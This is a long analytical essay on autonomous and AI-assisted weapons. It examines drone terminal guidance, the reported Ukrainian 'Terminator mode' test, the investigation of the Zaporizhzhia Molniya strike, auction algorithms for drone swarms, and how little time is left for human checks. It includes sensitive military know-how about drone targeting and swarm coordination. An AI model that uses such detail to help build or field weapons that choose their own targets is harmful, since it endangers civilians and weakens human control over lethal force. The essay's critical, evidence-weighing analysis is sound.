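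A person therefore knows the specific target, but the attack can still go wrong after the lock. Without a link, the pilot can't call it off if a bus pulls up beside the target. The tracker can also switch to a similar-looking vehicle, an error that corrupts a record in surveillance but here sends the warhead into the wrong truck.

Designers must also decide what a drone does if it loses its link before the pilot has locked on to a target. The VGI-9 has a "cruise control" that holds height, speed and direction until the drone leaves the jammed zone and the pilot can take over again. Other drones can search for targets themselves. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) reports that drones in Ukraine are increasingly able to choose their own targets when jamming prevents direct control. Jamming these drones can therefore shift the choice of target from a person to a machine.

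Claims about the hit rate come from people who use or sell the equipment. CSIS reports, from interviews with Ukrainian officials, drone operators and manufacturers, that automated navigation raises the success rate of engagements from about 10–20% to about 70–80%. It calls this a three- to fourfold improvement, though its own ranges imply anything from 3.5-fold to eightfold. Very skilled pilots succeed 30–50% of the time without it, so they gain much less. The main effect seems to be that ordinary soldiers, after as little as 30 minutes of training, do better than experts used to.

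These figures fit with another CSIS claim, that a target now takes one or two drones instead of eight or nine. At a 12% success rate an army needs about eight attempts per hit, and at 75% between one and two. But the agreement adds little if both sets of numbers come from the same people. The success rate also depends on what counts as an attempt. If half of all drones crash or lose their signal before lock-on, a 75% success rate after lock-on means fewer than 38% of launches succeed. Success here means that the drone reaches a tank or trench, though it may only damage it. The figures date from early 2025, and no independent trial seems to have tested them.

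### Weapons that search for a target

Israel's Harpy, a loitering weapon from the 1990s, circles over an area until it detects a radar transmission and then dives on the source. Its target profile is narrow because few civilian objects transmit like an air-defence radar. The enemy can avoid attack by switching the radar off. Newer weapons search with a camera, so they can attack things that transmit nothing, but many more civilian objects resemble targets in appearance than in their radio transmissions.

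Russia has used one such weapon, the V2U, in combat since February 2025. Serhii Beskrestnov, a radio specialist who advises Ukraine's defence minister, believes Russia is using it to train its neural network, according to Digi24's *O dronă rusă de tip „Molniya”, utilizată în atacul asupra Ucrainei*.

Ukraine may have done this earlier. Kokhanovskyy says a Ukrainian unit tested ten quadcopters near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar in about mid-2024. According to HuffPost Greece's *Εξολοθρευτές στο μέτωπο*, they flew three to five kilometres in around ten minutes, then switched to a "Terminator mode", in which a model searched for targets and attacked them. There was no radio link or video. "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead," he told New Scientist, as Tom's Hardware reports.

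If he is right, the profile excluded very little, and civilians' safety depended almost entirely on the choice of area. That could be defensible on a stretch of front with no civilians left in it, but it would not protect wounded or surrendering soldiers, whom the law also covers.

The evidence that a machine alone has chosen to kill people is still thin, although Tom's Hardware calls the interview the most compelling so far. Piloted drones inspected the area afterwards, and Kokhanovskyy described the result as a couple of soldiers and one truck. There is no footage of the attacks, he did not oversee the test, and other weapons could have killed the soldiers on such heavily contested ground. Even by his account, nobody knows what most of the ten drones hit. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) notes that Kyiv has not confirmed the test, and that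 weapons without a data link leave investigators few operator logs or video feeds.

The same difficulty applies to Ukraine's more recent tests in occupied Crimea. Mykhailo Fedorov, a former defence minister, says that a fully autonomous system attacked fuel stores and military equipment there and killed no civilians, according to Censor.NET's *Російські дрони з ШІ самостійно обирають ціль*. He didn't explain how anyone had checked this. The tests also appear to conflict with Ukraine's rule against using AI in the final stage of an attack. 24 Kanal reports that Major Danylo Polozhukhno, who serves in a Ukrainian drone regiment, has said his unit uses no drones that choose and strike targets without an operator.

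### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

The best-documented case is a Russian drone attack on the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. A Molniya, a small fixed-wing drone, was descending towards a petrol station when it failed to clear an apartment building, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering below, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*. The explosion killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student; Oleksii Svirin, 41; and Roman Karpii, 48.

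In August The New York Times published an investigation based on interviews with Ukrainian commanders, drone experts and the investigators who had examined the wreckage. They concluded that operators had sent the drone to the petrol station and left software to pick the exact target there, probably propane tanks. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) sets out the evidence point by point, and each piece supports a slightly different claim.

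| Finding | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| No control antennas, and no radio signals from a group of about six drones | No pilot was steering | The drones may have flown a fixed route to fixed coordinates |
| A camera and an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer that costs a few hundred dollars | The drone could run image recognition | The same parts can serve for navigation alone |
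| Stored pictures of the terrain | The drone could find its way without satellite signals | How it chose its target |
| Code for recognising certain classes of object | Engineers had trained the system to attack those classes | What the software matched on 6 July, if anything |
| Impact on a wall | The drone was close to the station | Which object it was heading for |

Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* states the point about the antenna explicitly and treats the code as the more important find. An expert from the Kharkiv Aviation Institute told the Times that engineers had trained the system in virtual reality to follow particular objects. A record of what the camera matched in the last seconds would settle the question, but nobody appears to have published one.

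Reports of the investigation also disagree about which drone the code came from. According to Meduza, officials said the computer in the drone that struck Zaporizhzhia was unencrypted, so experts could read it. Tom's Hardware mentions modules from this attack and from intact test drones. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) says the computers were found in the wreckage of other drones. The Times's reporters saw two drones that had failed to explode, and their article does not mention the remains of the one that killed three people.

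The drones may not all be alike, which would make code from a sister drone weaker evidence. Mediafax's *Dezvăluire. Rușii folosesc drone complet autonome, invizibile pentru detectoare și interferențele electromagnetice* reports that another Molniya without an antenna carried a different computer, a FlyCore FC-202.

Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the modules were its own, but this doesn't establish what software they ran. Russia has not publicly confirmed any of this, and the people who read the code work for Ukraine. Russia was probably flying drones over Zaporizhzhia that could pick their own targets. It is plausible but less certain that this particular drone did so.

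Kateryna Bondar, who researches military AI at CSIS, said that if the findings hold, this is the first documented case of a Russian drone of this kind killing civilians. Early in 2025, she had said that "killer robots" were not yet in use on the Ukrainian battlefield, according to Nover's *In Ukraine’s AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots*.

Even if the Ukrainian account is right in every detail, people chose to attack a petrol station next to an apartment building, and the software selected only which part of the station to hit. The three deaths also followed from a flying error, since the drone hit a wall on the way, and even perfect recognition of propane tanks would not have prevented them. Ukrainians have since put up about 240 miles of anti-drone netting in Zaporizhzhia and propped plastic sheeting at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse the image recognition.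 The sheeting may protect the tanks, but no one outside Russia knows what such a drone does when it finds no match.

### Why a street is harder than the sea

Missile defence is easier to automate than hunting for vehicles or people, so decades of service by systems like Phalanx give supporters of autonomous weapons little evidence that machines can do the harder task. Almost nothing harmless flies low and very fast straight at a warship, so an object's movement is good evidence of what it is and what it will do. The crew usually knows roughly which friendly aircraft are nearby. The gun also has a short range, and the crew can switch it off when the danger has passed.

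The base rate of real targets is much lower in a city than at sea, which reduces precision even if the software works equally well in both places. Suppose, using invented figures, that a system recognises 95% of real targets and mistakes 0.1% of other objects for targets. At sea, it examines ten missiles and 40 harmless objects. It fires at nine or ten of the missiles, and the expected number of wrong shots is 0.04. In a city, it examines ten military vehicles and 4,990 civilian ones. It attacks nine or ten of the military vehicles but also about five civilian ones, so roughly a third of its attacks are mistakes. An analyst who checked the matches before the system fired could weed out the five false alarms in a few minutes.

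The software would also make more mistakes in the city. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, contrasts the open sky with a street full of rubble, burned-out cars and fighters who hide among civilians. Ramos, who led an American Ranger platoon in Afghanistan, accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean. He argues that close ground combat requires judgement that more data will not supply. For example, a child crouching by a road may be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb.

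Ramos is right that a profile can't separate cases that look the same to the sensor. Whether a civilian has lost protection from attack can depend on what that person is doing and why, and a picture may not show either. But a soldier who sees only the same picture for the same few seconds can't separate them any better. Ramos's own story shows this. In 2009 he had radio intercepts, reports from his snipers and confirmation from a machine-gun team, which all agreed. He authorised his men to fire, but they engaged the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded.

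A person's advantage is mostly that they can get more information by waiting, moving closer or radioing someone. Designers can give a weapon some of this ability by making it hold fire when the match is doubtful. That is easy to accept for a ship's gun, which can still be used later. But a one-way drone with ten minutes of battery left will be wasted if it doesn't hit something, so whoever sets its threshold for attacking has a reason to set it low.

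## Whether automation enlarges human capacities or adds new ones

Some of the systems described so far do work that people already did, but faster or for more cases. Others do things that no soldier could do. This difference affects how well people can control the systems. Someone who can do a task can check the machine by redoing its work, given time. If the task is beyond people, they can judge the machine only by its results.

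There is no standard test for telling the two apart. The three questions below are a home-made one:

1. Given the same inputs, could enough people with enough time do the task?
2. Could they do it in the time available?
3. Could they do it at all, even for a single case, without the machine?

A "yes" to the first question means that people could do the task by a method they understand. Carrying out a program's arithmetic by hand does not count, because clerks with pencils could in principle work through every multiplication in a neural network, and every program would then pass. If the answer to the third question is also yes, the machine enlarges something people can do, and if it is no, the machine adds something new.

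| Task | 1. Enough people and time | 2. In the time available | 3. Even a single case | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searching drone video for vehicles | Yes | Not at present volumes | Yes | Enlarges |
| Making an image from radar echoes | Yes, by calculation from recorded echoes | No | No, people can't sense radio waves | Adds a sense |
| Scoring a whole population | Yes, by their own criteria | No | Yes, one file at a time | Enlarges |
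| Searching possible plans | Yes | Only for small problems | Yes | Enlarges |
| Intercepting a rocket in under a second | Yes, on paper | No | No | Adds a reflex |
| Coordinating many drones in flight | Yes, on paper | No | Only with a few drones | Borderline |

Searching for the best plan can take people far too long, even when they can check a single plan quickly. There are ten billion ways to assign ten interceptors to ten missiles. Ten thousand clerks, each evaluating one plan a minute without sleeping, would need almost two years to get through them. A battle manager can therefore confirm that the software's plan would work, but not that it is the best.

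Interception fails for a different reason, which is that people are too slow. A rocket fired from 100 metres away at 300 metres a second arrives in a third of a second, and a person needs about a quarter of a second just to press a button after seeing a flash. The calculation is school physics, so the crew could check it from the radar record, but only after the outcome is settled.

Radar imaging begins with a new capacity, since people cannot sense radar echoes. A computer then turns the echoes into a picture, which an analyst can learn to read with the skill people already have at interpreting pictures.

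### How drones divide up targets

Coordinating many drones is the hardest case to classify. A central computer could assign a target to each drone, but the whole group would then depend on one machine and its radio links. Engineers therefore also have the drones divide the targets among themselves, often by auction. *Consensus-Based Decentralized Auctions for Robust Task Allocation* (Choi, Brunet and How, 2009) presents two such methods for fleets of autonomous vehicles, and researchers still use one of them as a benchmark for newer work.

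Each drone keeps a table showing the best bid so far for each target and which drone made it. In the simpler method, as Lott and Honary (2026), in *Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communication*, describe it, the auction runs like this:

1. Each drone calculates what every target would cost it, for example in distance, and bids for the best one on which it can beat the recorded bid.
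2. It broadcasts the lines of its table that have changed.
3. Every drone that receives them keeps the better bid for each target. A fixed rule settles ties.
4. A drone that has lost its target bids again.

Suppose three drones have found three targets, at these invented distances in kilometres:

| Drone | Launcher | Radar | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 4 | 7 |
| B | 3 | 8 | 9 |
| C | 6 | 5 | 4 |

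In the first round, A and B bid for the launcher and C bids for the truck. After the exchange, B's table shows that A is closer to the launcher, so B gives it up. B can't beat C's bid for the truck, so it bids 8 for the radar, and no other drone bids for it. After two rounds, each drone has its own target without a person or central computer having assigned it.

The result comes quickly but is not very good. The drones fly 14 km in total, and the last one arrives after 8 km. If A took the radar and B the launcher, the total would be 11 km and no drone would fly more than 4 km. A's bid reflects its own distance but not how much farther B must fly without the launcher. *Grouping Auction-Consensus Algorithm for Decentralized Task Allocation in Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) makes a related criticism of the more elaborate method, in which drones bid for several targets in sequence, because it treats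 the targets as independent. The paper proposes letting drones bid for clusters of neighbouring targets instead.

Lost messages do more damage. If jamming blocks everything sent to B, B never receives A's bid, so both drones attack the launcher and neither attacks the radar. If only the link from A to B fails, C can relay the bid.

Lott and Honary tested six methods in simulations, mostly with four robots that had to visit ten targets. As communication got worse, bidding for several targets in sequence stopped producing reliable agreements in advance. Two other methods kept working in every condition tested. In one, each robot solves the whole assignment for itself. In the other, each robot predicts what its teammates will do, which is closer to how an experienced infantry squad works. The simulations had stationary targets and no enemy fire. Messages for avoiding collisions also always got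 through, which would be unlikely under jamming.

Three pilots could hold the same auction by radio, and fighter pilots do something like it when they call out which aircraft each will attack. Fifty pilots could not, because one round would last two and a half minutes if each bid took three seconds to read out on a shared channel. A drone flying at 20 metres a second would cover 3 km in that time, so the first bids would be out of date before the last pilot had spoken. Human staffs avoid the problem by giving each unit a sector or having one controller assign the targets. Both methods take much less talking, but sectors leave some units idle when all the targets turn up in one of them.

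People can reach the same goal by another method and do every sum in the auction by hand, but they can't keep fifty moving parties in agreement through constant rebidding. Maintaining that agreement is best counted as a new capacity, though it belongs to the group rather than to any one machine.

Wood and colleagues warn that a swarm's "reasoning" may be fully alien to humans, which would make it hard to oversee an attack or review it afterwards. This is a serious worry for drones that learn to cooperate by trial and error in simulation, but much less so for drones that bid for targets in an auction, because a log of the bids shows why each drone went where it did. People also choose the bidding formula. If it counts only distance, a drone will choose a nearby truck over a distant launcher, and an officer can object to that before the drones take off.

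### More of the same

One view is that automating these faculties is not fundamentally new. In *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, Kahn (2025) traces a step-by-step shift of work from the crew to the weapon, starting with the Norden bombsight of the Second World War, which calculated for the bombardier when to release. In Vietnam, operators marked a target with a laser and the bomb followed the laser. Guidance kits in the late 1990s needed only coordinates. With the target recognition now in development, the operator sets the kinds of target and an area, called the "kill box".

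Kahn also argues that keeping a person at the controls can make things worse. In its manual, the Navy tells F/A-18 fighter pilots to stay out of the loop and monitor while a catapult launches them from an aircraft carrier, because the flight computer sets the climb angle more reliably and their corrections make a crash more likely.

The person's role changes at the last step, although the engineering may be continuous. A bombardier, a laser operator and someone typing in coordinates all pick one object or place, whereas someone who sets a kill box picks a category of target, and the weapon's sensor determines which member of it gets hit. Kahn could fairly answer that this change happened long ago, since anti-radar weapons like the Harpy have searched for a category of target for decades. The change in the person's role would still be real, but this history counts against the idea that AI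 caused it.

The catapult is also an unusually favourable example because every launch has the same correct outcome, and the Navy can see at once whether the aircraft is flying. After an air strike, by contrast, people may not know for months, if ever, who was in the building.

### The machine reaches the verdict

A 2026 essay in War on the Rocks, an American defence publication, takes the opposite view. It argues that earlier technology gave armies more speed, accuracy or scale, but a human had already decided what to hit. AI "reaches the verdict itself", faster than anyone can question it. The essay accepts that automated air defences are close to a precedent, but says they work only in a narrow range of situations, with limits that people set in advance.

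"Verdict" here can mean either the finding that an object is a launcher or the decision to attack it. Machines have long classified objects in this way. In 2003, the Patriot battery's software had already classified the British Tornado as a missile when the battery's crew fired. The essay concerns decision-support systems, which leave a person to decide whether to attack.

The essay's best example also counts against its claim. In it, a commander responsible for many deaths is in a compound where a strike would be lawful. He is also in touch through a back channel with a faction exploring a ceasefire, and he is about to leave for an unknown destination. Under British targeting doctrine, a legal adviser says whether forces could strike and a policy adviser says whether they should. The essay holds that no algorithm can settle the second question. If that is right, the machine has not made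 the most important judgment, although a hurried officer may treat its output as if it had.

The essay is more convincing about learning from mistakes. After an American strike in Kabul hit the wrong target in 2021, investigators reconstructed what the analysts had seen and assumed. They could not do that for a system that nominates targets in a way nobody can trace. But if the army has kept the inputs and the exact version of the model, investigators can rerun the case many times, changing one detail each time. They can't do this with an analyst, who would remember the footage from the first viewing.

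### Cheap prediction and scarce judgement

The economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay think that automation makes people more important in war. In *Prediction and Judgment* (2021), they argue that AI lowers the cost of prediction and so raises the value of the good data and clear judgement it needs. Their earlier essay, *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020), compares this to people buying more butter when bread gets cheaper.

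Prediction here means filling in missing information, including about the present, so recognising a tank counts. Judgement means assessing how good or bad each outcome would be. In the earlier rule for choosing a cut-off score, p > C / (B + C), the probability p is a prediction, while B and C are judgements that cannot be derived from phone records, however many are collected.

Goldfarb and Lindsay sort military work by these two requirements:

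| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| **Clear goals** | Machines do well: logistics, administration | Automation is risky: weapons that hit the wrong target |
| **Difficult judgement** | People and machines together: intelligence, planning | People do better: strategy, command |

The most dangerous combination, shown in the top right box, is a clear instruction and poor data. A weapon will carry out the instruction anyway, whereas a confused officer may stop and ask for clarification.

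They also expect enemies to respond. An opponent who can't beat the predictions can change the problem, or use disinformation or moral controversy against the people who supply the judgement. Wars might then last longer and settle less.

However, Goldfarb and Lindsay's argument doesn't show that an army will use more judgement when judgement becomes more valuable. They themselves point out that if commanders can specify their judgement in advance, one decision can cover a great many cases, and authority moves to the top. According to the testimonies about Gaza, something like this happened when commanders set a cut-off and a limit on bystander deaths, which then applied to thousands of people. Each judgement mattered enormously, but there were few of them per strike.

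*War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) adds that armies which adopt AI will probably standardise their procedures further to suit it. That would move work towards the left of the table, where machines do better, but the article warns that it could also make administration unmanageably complex.

Newer software also makes prediction and judgement harder to tell apart. A program with records of 500 of a general's past decisions could estimate how much that general values a depot compared with an air base. In Goldfarb and Lindsay's terms this is still a prediction, though one about a person's judgement. The estimate might be good enough for routine cases, but it would be least reliable when a staff would most want it, in a situation the general had never faced.

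### The substitution myth

Researchers who study people at work in control rooms and cockpits object to the idea that a machine simply takes over a function. Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues (2013), in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*, trace the objection to Klaus Christoffersen and David Woods, who called it an error to think that a machine's activity can replace a person's "without otherwise affecting the operation of the system". This error is usually called the substitution myth. Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra*, base their case against lists like Fitts's on the same point, and suggest asking instead how people and machines can get along.

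The people who remain have to monitor the machine and coordinate with it. Hoffman, Sarter and colleagues (2018), in *Myths of automation and their implications for military procurement*, say that operators get new tasks rather than fewer, and need to be highly trained. In the Maven Smart System, for example, the software finds vehicles, but people label the training images, notice when accuracy drops in snow and retrain the models overnight.

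Bradshaw and colleagues also cite what Woods and Erik Hollnagel call the law of stretched systems, which holds that organisations use any improvement to work harder and faster. The launcher detector described earlier cut an analyst's work from 10,000 vehicles to 244 flagged ones. If the army then gives the same analyst 40 times as much imagery, there will be 9,760 flagged vehicles to check, almost as many as before. The work will also be different, because most of the original vehicles were obviously harmless, while every flagged one looks enough like a launcher to have set off an alarm.

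This is the most useful of the four positions for planning a headquarters, but it is hard to prove wrong. Almost any new machine changes the remaining work, so finding a change proves little. The size of the change matters more. In the first version of the example, the analyst's job changed in character and also shrank by 98%, and an army short of analysts would care more about the reduction. Whether the job shrinks or grows back depends on what commanders do with the time saved.

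The idea of substitution is also closer to the truth where nobody did the job before. Bradshaw and colleagues accept that humans could never do some tasks, such as those needing ultra-precise movement. Trophy, when fitted to a tank, shoots down rockets, which no crew member did before. But the crew still has to learn when to switch it on, because the fragments it fires could hit soldiers walking alongside.

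Christoffersen and Woods (2002), in *How to make automated systems team players*, advise designers to ensure from the start that people can see what the machine is doing and will do next, and that they can easily redirect it. A drone auction could meet both requirements if a screen showed the current winners and an operator could withdraw a target, though jamming might prevent both.

### When more becomes different

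By the three questions above, scoring a whole population only enlarges what an intelligence officer does with one file. Many people will feel that this misses something, because they worry about what happens when the task takes almost no effort, and the questions cover only the task itself.

Watching people used to take a lot of labor. East Germany's secret police had about 90,000 staff and well over 100,000 informants in a country of some 16 million, and still had to choose whom to follow closely. They needed a reason, good or bad, to choose someone, so suspicion usually came before surveillance. When software can search everybody's phone records, it can flag people whom nobody had suspected.

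Reversing the order also changes the results. Suppose a scoring program finds 80% of fighters and wrongly flags 2% of civilians. Officers first use it on 1,000 people named by informants, 300 of whom are fighters. It flags 240 fighters and 14 civilians, so about 94% of the flags are right. They then run it on a million adults, including 20,000 fighters. It flags 16,000 fighters and 19,600 civilians, so about 55% of the flags are wrong. The program's error rates are the same in both cases, but informants had narrowed the first group to people who were much more likely to be fighters, and nobody had narrowed the second.

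The lack of a sharp boundary between scoring 1,000 people and scoring all 2.3 million people of Gaza doesn't show that the two are alike. A sceptic could argue that if scoring 1,000 people is ordinary intelligence work, scoring 1,001 must be too, and so on up to the whole population. But by the same reasoning, no number of grains of sand would ever make a heap.

An increase in an existing capacity can reasonably be counted as a new capacity when it removes a limit that some protection depended on. Producing ten battle plans instead of three removes no such limit, because the commander still carries out only one. Scoring everyone in a population does remove one. The law has long required armies to presume that a person is a civilian in case of doubt, and most people were also protected in practice because no army had the resources to investigate them. Automated scoring has removed that practical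 protection, although the legal rule still stands.

This change comes partly from how armies use the software. An army could let its analysts score only people against whom they already had other evidence. This would restore the old order of events with the same program, but the army would miss fighters whom no informant had named.

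## Speed and the time left for a human check

A person can correct or stop a machine only if there is time to do it. When a weapon is already on its way, the time available is:

time for a person = distance at detection / closing speed − time the system needs to detect, aim and intercept

Closing speed is how fast the gap between the weapon and its target shrinks. The distance at detection often depends more on geometry than on sensor quality. A missile skimming the sea at 5 m stays hidden behind the curve of the earth until it is close. A ship's radar can first detect it at a distance in kilometres of roughly 4.12 × (√radar height + √missile height), with both heights in metres. For a radar 20 m above the water, that is about 28 km. A missile covers this distance in 93 seconds at 300 m/s and in 28 seconds at 1,000 m/s.

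Suppose, using invented figures, that the ship's system needs 10 seconds to confirm the track and aim, and its interceptor needs another 8 to reach the missile. The crew then has about 75 seconds to think about the slower missile and 10 for the faster one. If the captain wants to keep 10 seconds for a second shot, the crew has no time to think about the faster missile.

The rocket fired from 100 m away in the earlier example leaves the crew a third of a second at most. Even if the tank's defences worked instantly, the crew would have five seconds only if the same rocket were fired from 1.5 km away. The crew can only decide beforehand whether to switch the system on. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) argue in *Meaningful Human Command* that as robots become more autonomous, the human role generally moves from control to command, in which a leader sets the aim and the acceptable risk in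 advance. That describes the rocket case well, but it is less persuasive where a person would have time to check.

Defenders can also gain time. A radar on an aircraft at 3,000 m could in theory detect the same sea-skimming missiles from 235 km away, which would give almost four minutes' warning of the faster one. A faster system also helps if its owner gives the crew the seconds it saves. Cutting the system's 18 seconds to 8 would double the crew's time against the faster missile.

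### Reacting and deciding

Drone racing is a good way to measure human reactions because pilots fly by video and all follow the same course. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) describes an autonomous racer called Swift that took 40 milliseconds to turn sensor data into a command. Expert pilots take 220 milliseconds on average. At 22 m/s, roughly Swift's top speed, a drone travels 0.9 m in 40 milliseconds and 4.8 m in 220.

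| Event | Time |
|---|---|
| Swift turns sensor data into a command | 0.04 seconds |
| An expert drone pilot does the same | 0.22 seconds |
| A rocket arrives from 100 m away | 0.33 seconds |
| A missile at 1,000 m/s arrives from the radar horizon | 28 seconds |
| A missile at 300 m/s arrives from the radar horizon | 93 seconds |
| A US Air Force crew works out three ways to attack a target | About 16 minutes |
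| An intercontinental nuclear missile reaches its target | About 30 minutes |

The pilots' 220-millisecond reaction time was for a practised response to something they expected. Judging an unfamiliar situation takes far longer, and the Air Force crews took 16 minutes. Ten seconds is some 40 times as long as the pilots' reaction time, but a ship's crew might not be able to find out in that time whether a radar contact is a friendly aircraft. Human reflexes are fast enough for most of the weapons in the table, but there is too little time to get more information.

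### Machines against champions

Swift raced three human champions in 2022 and won 15 of 25 races. It took off 120 milliseconds sooner on average, and its fastest race beat the best human time by half a second. Quick reactions explain only part of that lead, because Swift also flew tighter turns.

Newer racing drones need less equipment. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes a drone with a single camera and a small onboard neural network that sends commands to the motors 500 times a second. In April 2025 the drone won a knockout tournament in Abu Dhabi against three human world champions. None of the three finished the course against it, and the drone didn't finish the final either. It finished the two earlier rounds in 17.18 and 16.59 seconds, while the fastest human finisher in the tournament took 19.14 seconds.

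Live Science's *World's fastest AI-powered racing drone outflies the best human pilots* reports that the drone had no preloaded map of the course, but the team's paper describes comparing the drone's camera images with a map of the gates. A racing drone has data on what to look for and roughly where to find it, which a weapon searching a street lacks.

In 2023 tests, software flew the X-62A, a modified F-16, in mock dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot, according to El Cronista's *US Armed Forces adapted the X-62A fighter jet with AI*. The following year, an AI-controlled F-16 carrying Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall pursued a crewed jet at more than 550 mph, Copp (2024) reported in *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride*.

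According to New Atlas' *X-62A completes first fully autonomous air intercepts via live sensors*, such flights usually relied on simulated sensor data. In April 2026 the X-62A, with a safety pilot on board, instead used a real infrared sensor to follow a T-38 jet. Its manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, announced in *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) that the X-62A flew itself into an intercept position 27 times in eight flights. By July, the Pentagon's research agency DARPA (2026) was letting software fly ordinary F-16s fitted with a conversion kit, which lets the pilot take back control with a switch.

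None of these announcements includes a score against human pilots, and flying into position is a different task from deciding to shoot. The next step is combat beyond visual range, according to Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge*. The Swedish manufacturer Saab has already flown its own software on a Gripen E fighter in such scenarios (Airforce Technology's *Saab tests in-house AI agent in Gripen E beyond-visual-range trials*). The Bulgarian news site Taralej notes that Saab has not published detailed results.

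Fast reactions are a weaker reason for automation at longer range. Two jets flying towards each other, each at 250 m/s, take 200 seconds to close a gap of 100 km, though a missile would cross it sooner. DARPA's programme manager, Brigadier General James Valpiani, gives a different reason for using AI at such ranges, saying it could help people manage complexity. He adds that "many hard questions remain" about how well combat AI performs and how far people can trust it.

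### Imposed and chosen speed

A ship's crew must respond to an incoming missile in time or they may lose the ship. An attacking force often sets its own deadline. One way to tell an imposed deadline from a chosen one is to ask what would happen if the decision took twice as long. If the target is a headquarters that has been in the same place for a year, the delay would usually make no difference.

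Mobile targets fall in between. Suppose software nominates 100 vehicles as rocket launchers and is wrong about 20 of them. A five-minute check would catch 15 of the 20 errors, but launchers stay in one place for only half an hour on average. If they are equally likely to leave at any moment, about 15% will leave during the check.

| Policy | Launchers hit | Other vehicles hit |
|---|---|---|
| Strike at once | 80 | 20 |
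| Check for five minutes, then strike | 68 | At most 5 |

All these figures are invented, and the table assumes that every strike hits and the check never rejects a real launcher. With the check, strikes hit 12 fewer launchers and at least 15 fewer other vehicles. A commander under rocket fire might reasonably refuse that trade, while one attacking parked launchers far from the front should find it easy to accept. If the targets are buildings, the check prevents almost no valid strikes.

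Much of the time that software saves in an attack was previously spent on clerical work. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said that people used to move detections by hand between eight or nine systems before the Maven Smart System combined those systems (Lyngaas, 2026, *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*). Copying a target into another program did not improve anyone's check of it. If combining the systems saves 20 minutes, an army could spend five of them on verification and still attack 15 minutes sooner.

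Whether armies do this is a matter of policy. Gary Corn, a former legal adviser to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told Lyngaas that the Pentagon's present approach is to "sprint as fast as we can with scissors". Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate* that witnesses at a congressional hearing in September 2026 warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI. Approval given in a few seconds is especially hard to justify when the attacking side set the deadline itself.

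### Must the slower side lose?

The usual argument for speed comes from the American colonel John Boyd, who described combat as a repeating loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting (the "OODA loop"). Each action changes the situation, so the slower side bases its decisions on a situation that no longer exists and falls further behind with every round. An opinion article in The Jerusalem Post applies this argument to AI and predicts that whoever sees, understands, decides and acts first will increasingly hold the decisive advantage.

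The argument holds for a duel in which both sides decide equally well. If two ships fire similar missiles at each other, the one that fires a minute earlier has an advantage. But the extra speed may bring more mistakes. Eight of Swift's ten defeats came from collisions, and only two from being slower than the human. Bahnam and colleagues found the same trade-off among their own networks, where the more aggressive ones flew faster but less reliably than the more cautious ones.

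In January 2026 MinChan Kim, a South Korean world champion, beat a faster autonomous drone in a best-of-nine final. The drone, flown by TII Racing, had just set the fastest autonomous lap of the event (Business Wire's *A2RL Drone Championship Sets the Pace for AI in Autonomous Flight* (2026)). According to Khaleej Times, Kim often let the drone lead the early races and flew clean, measured lines. At four wins each, the drone hit a gate and could not recover. The result shows that the slower side can win, but the match was close enough to have gone the other way, so it doesn't show that patience generally wins.

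Caution is more useful in racing than in some kinds of combat, because a pilot who finishes safely can still win, while an interceptor that arrives late is useless. War also has bottlenecks that a race lacks. If an attack takes an hour and the decision takes ten minutes of that, making the decision instantly shortens the attack by only a sixth. The rest depends on flying time, fuel and the supply of missiles.

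The Jerusalem Post article says that AI lets commanders focus on risk and context, but also that they will have to exercise this judgement in ever shorter decision cycles. These claims are in tension, because an army that uses a minute to strike earlier cannot also use it for more thought.

### Two automated forces

Speed creates a further problem when both sides automate their replies. Suppose one side's patrol drone strays across a border because of a navigation fault. The other side's defences shoot it down, and the first side's software treats the shot as an attack and fires at the battery that fired it, although neither government has decided to start a war.

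Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, distinguish two ways this can happen. In accidental escalation, a state does something it did not intend, such as sending the stray drone. In inadvertent escalation, it acts on purpose without knowing it has crossed the opponent's red line. They warn that automation can link events more tightly, so that one action directly triggers the next and people have little time or opportunity to step in.

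In a simple model, the rule for replying determines whether an exchange of fire grows, and speed determines whether people have time to stop it. Suppose each side replies after five seconds with 1.5 times as many weapons as it has just faced. If the exchange starts with one shot, the twelfth reply comes after a minute and uses about 130 weapons. If officers instead take ten minutes over each reply, the exchange needs two hours to reach that size, and leaders can telephone each other long before then. If each side replies with only 0.8 times as many weapons, the exchange dies out after about five shots in total, however fast the machines are.

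The usual analogy is the American stock-market crash of 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones index fell by about 9% and then recovered most of the loss, much of it within minutes. Regulators traced the sharpest fall to an automated order to sell a large number of futures (contracts to trade later at a set price). The program adjusted its sales to the volume of trading and ignored the price. High-speed trading programs bought the contracts and passed them back and forth, which raised the volume, so the selling program sold faster. In one 14-second period, the high-speed programs traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. Prosecutors later charged a London trader with contributing to the crash by placing orders he meant to cancel, so the regulators' account may be incomplete.

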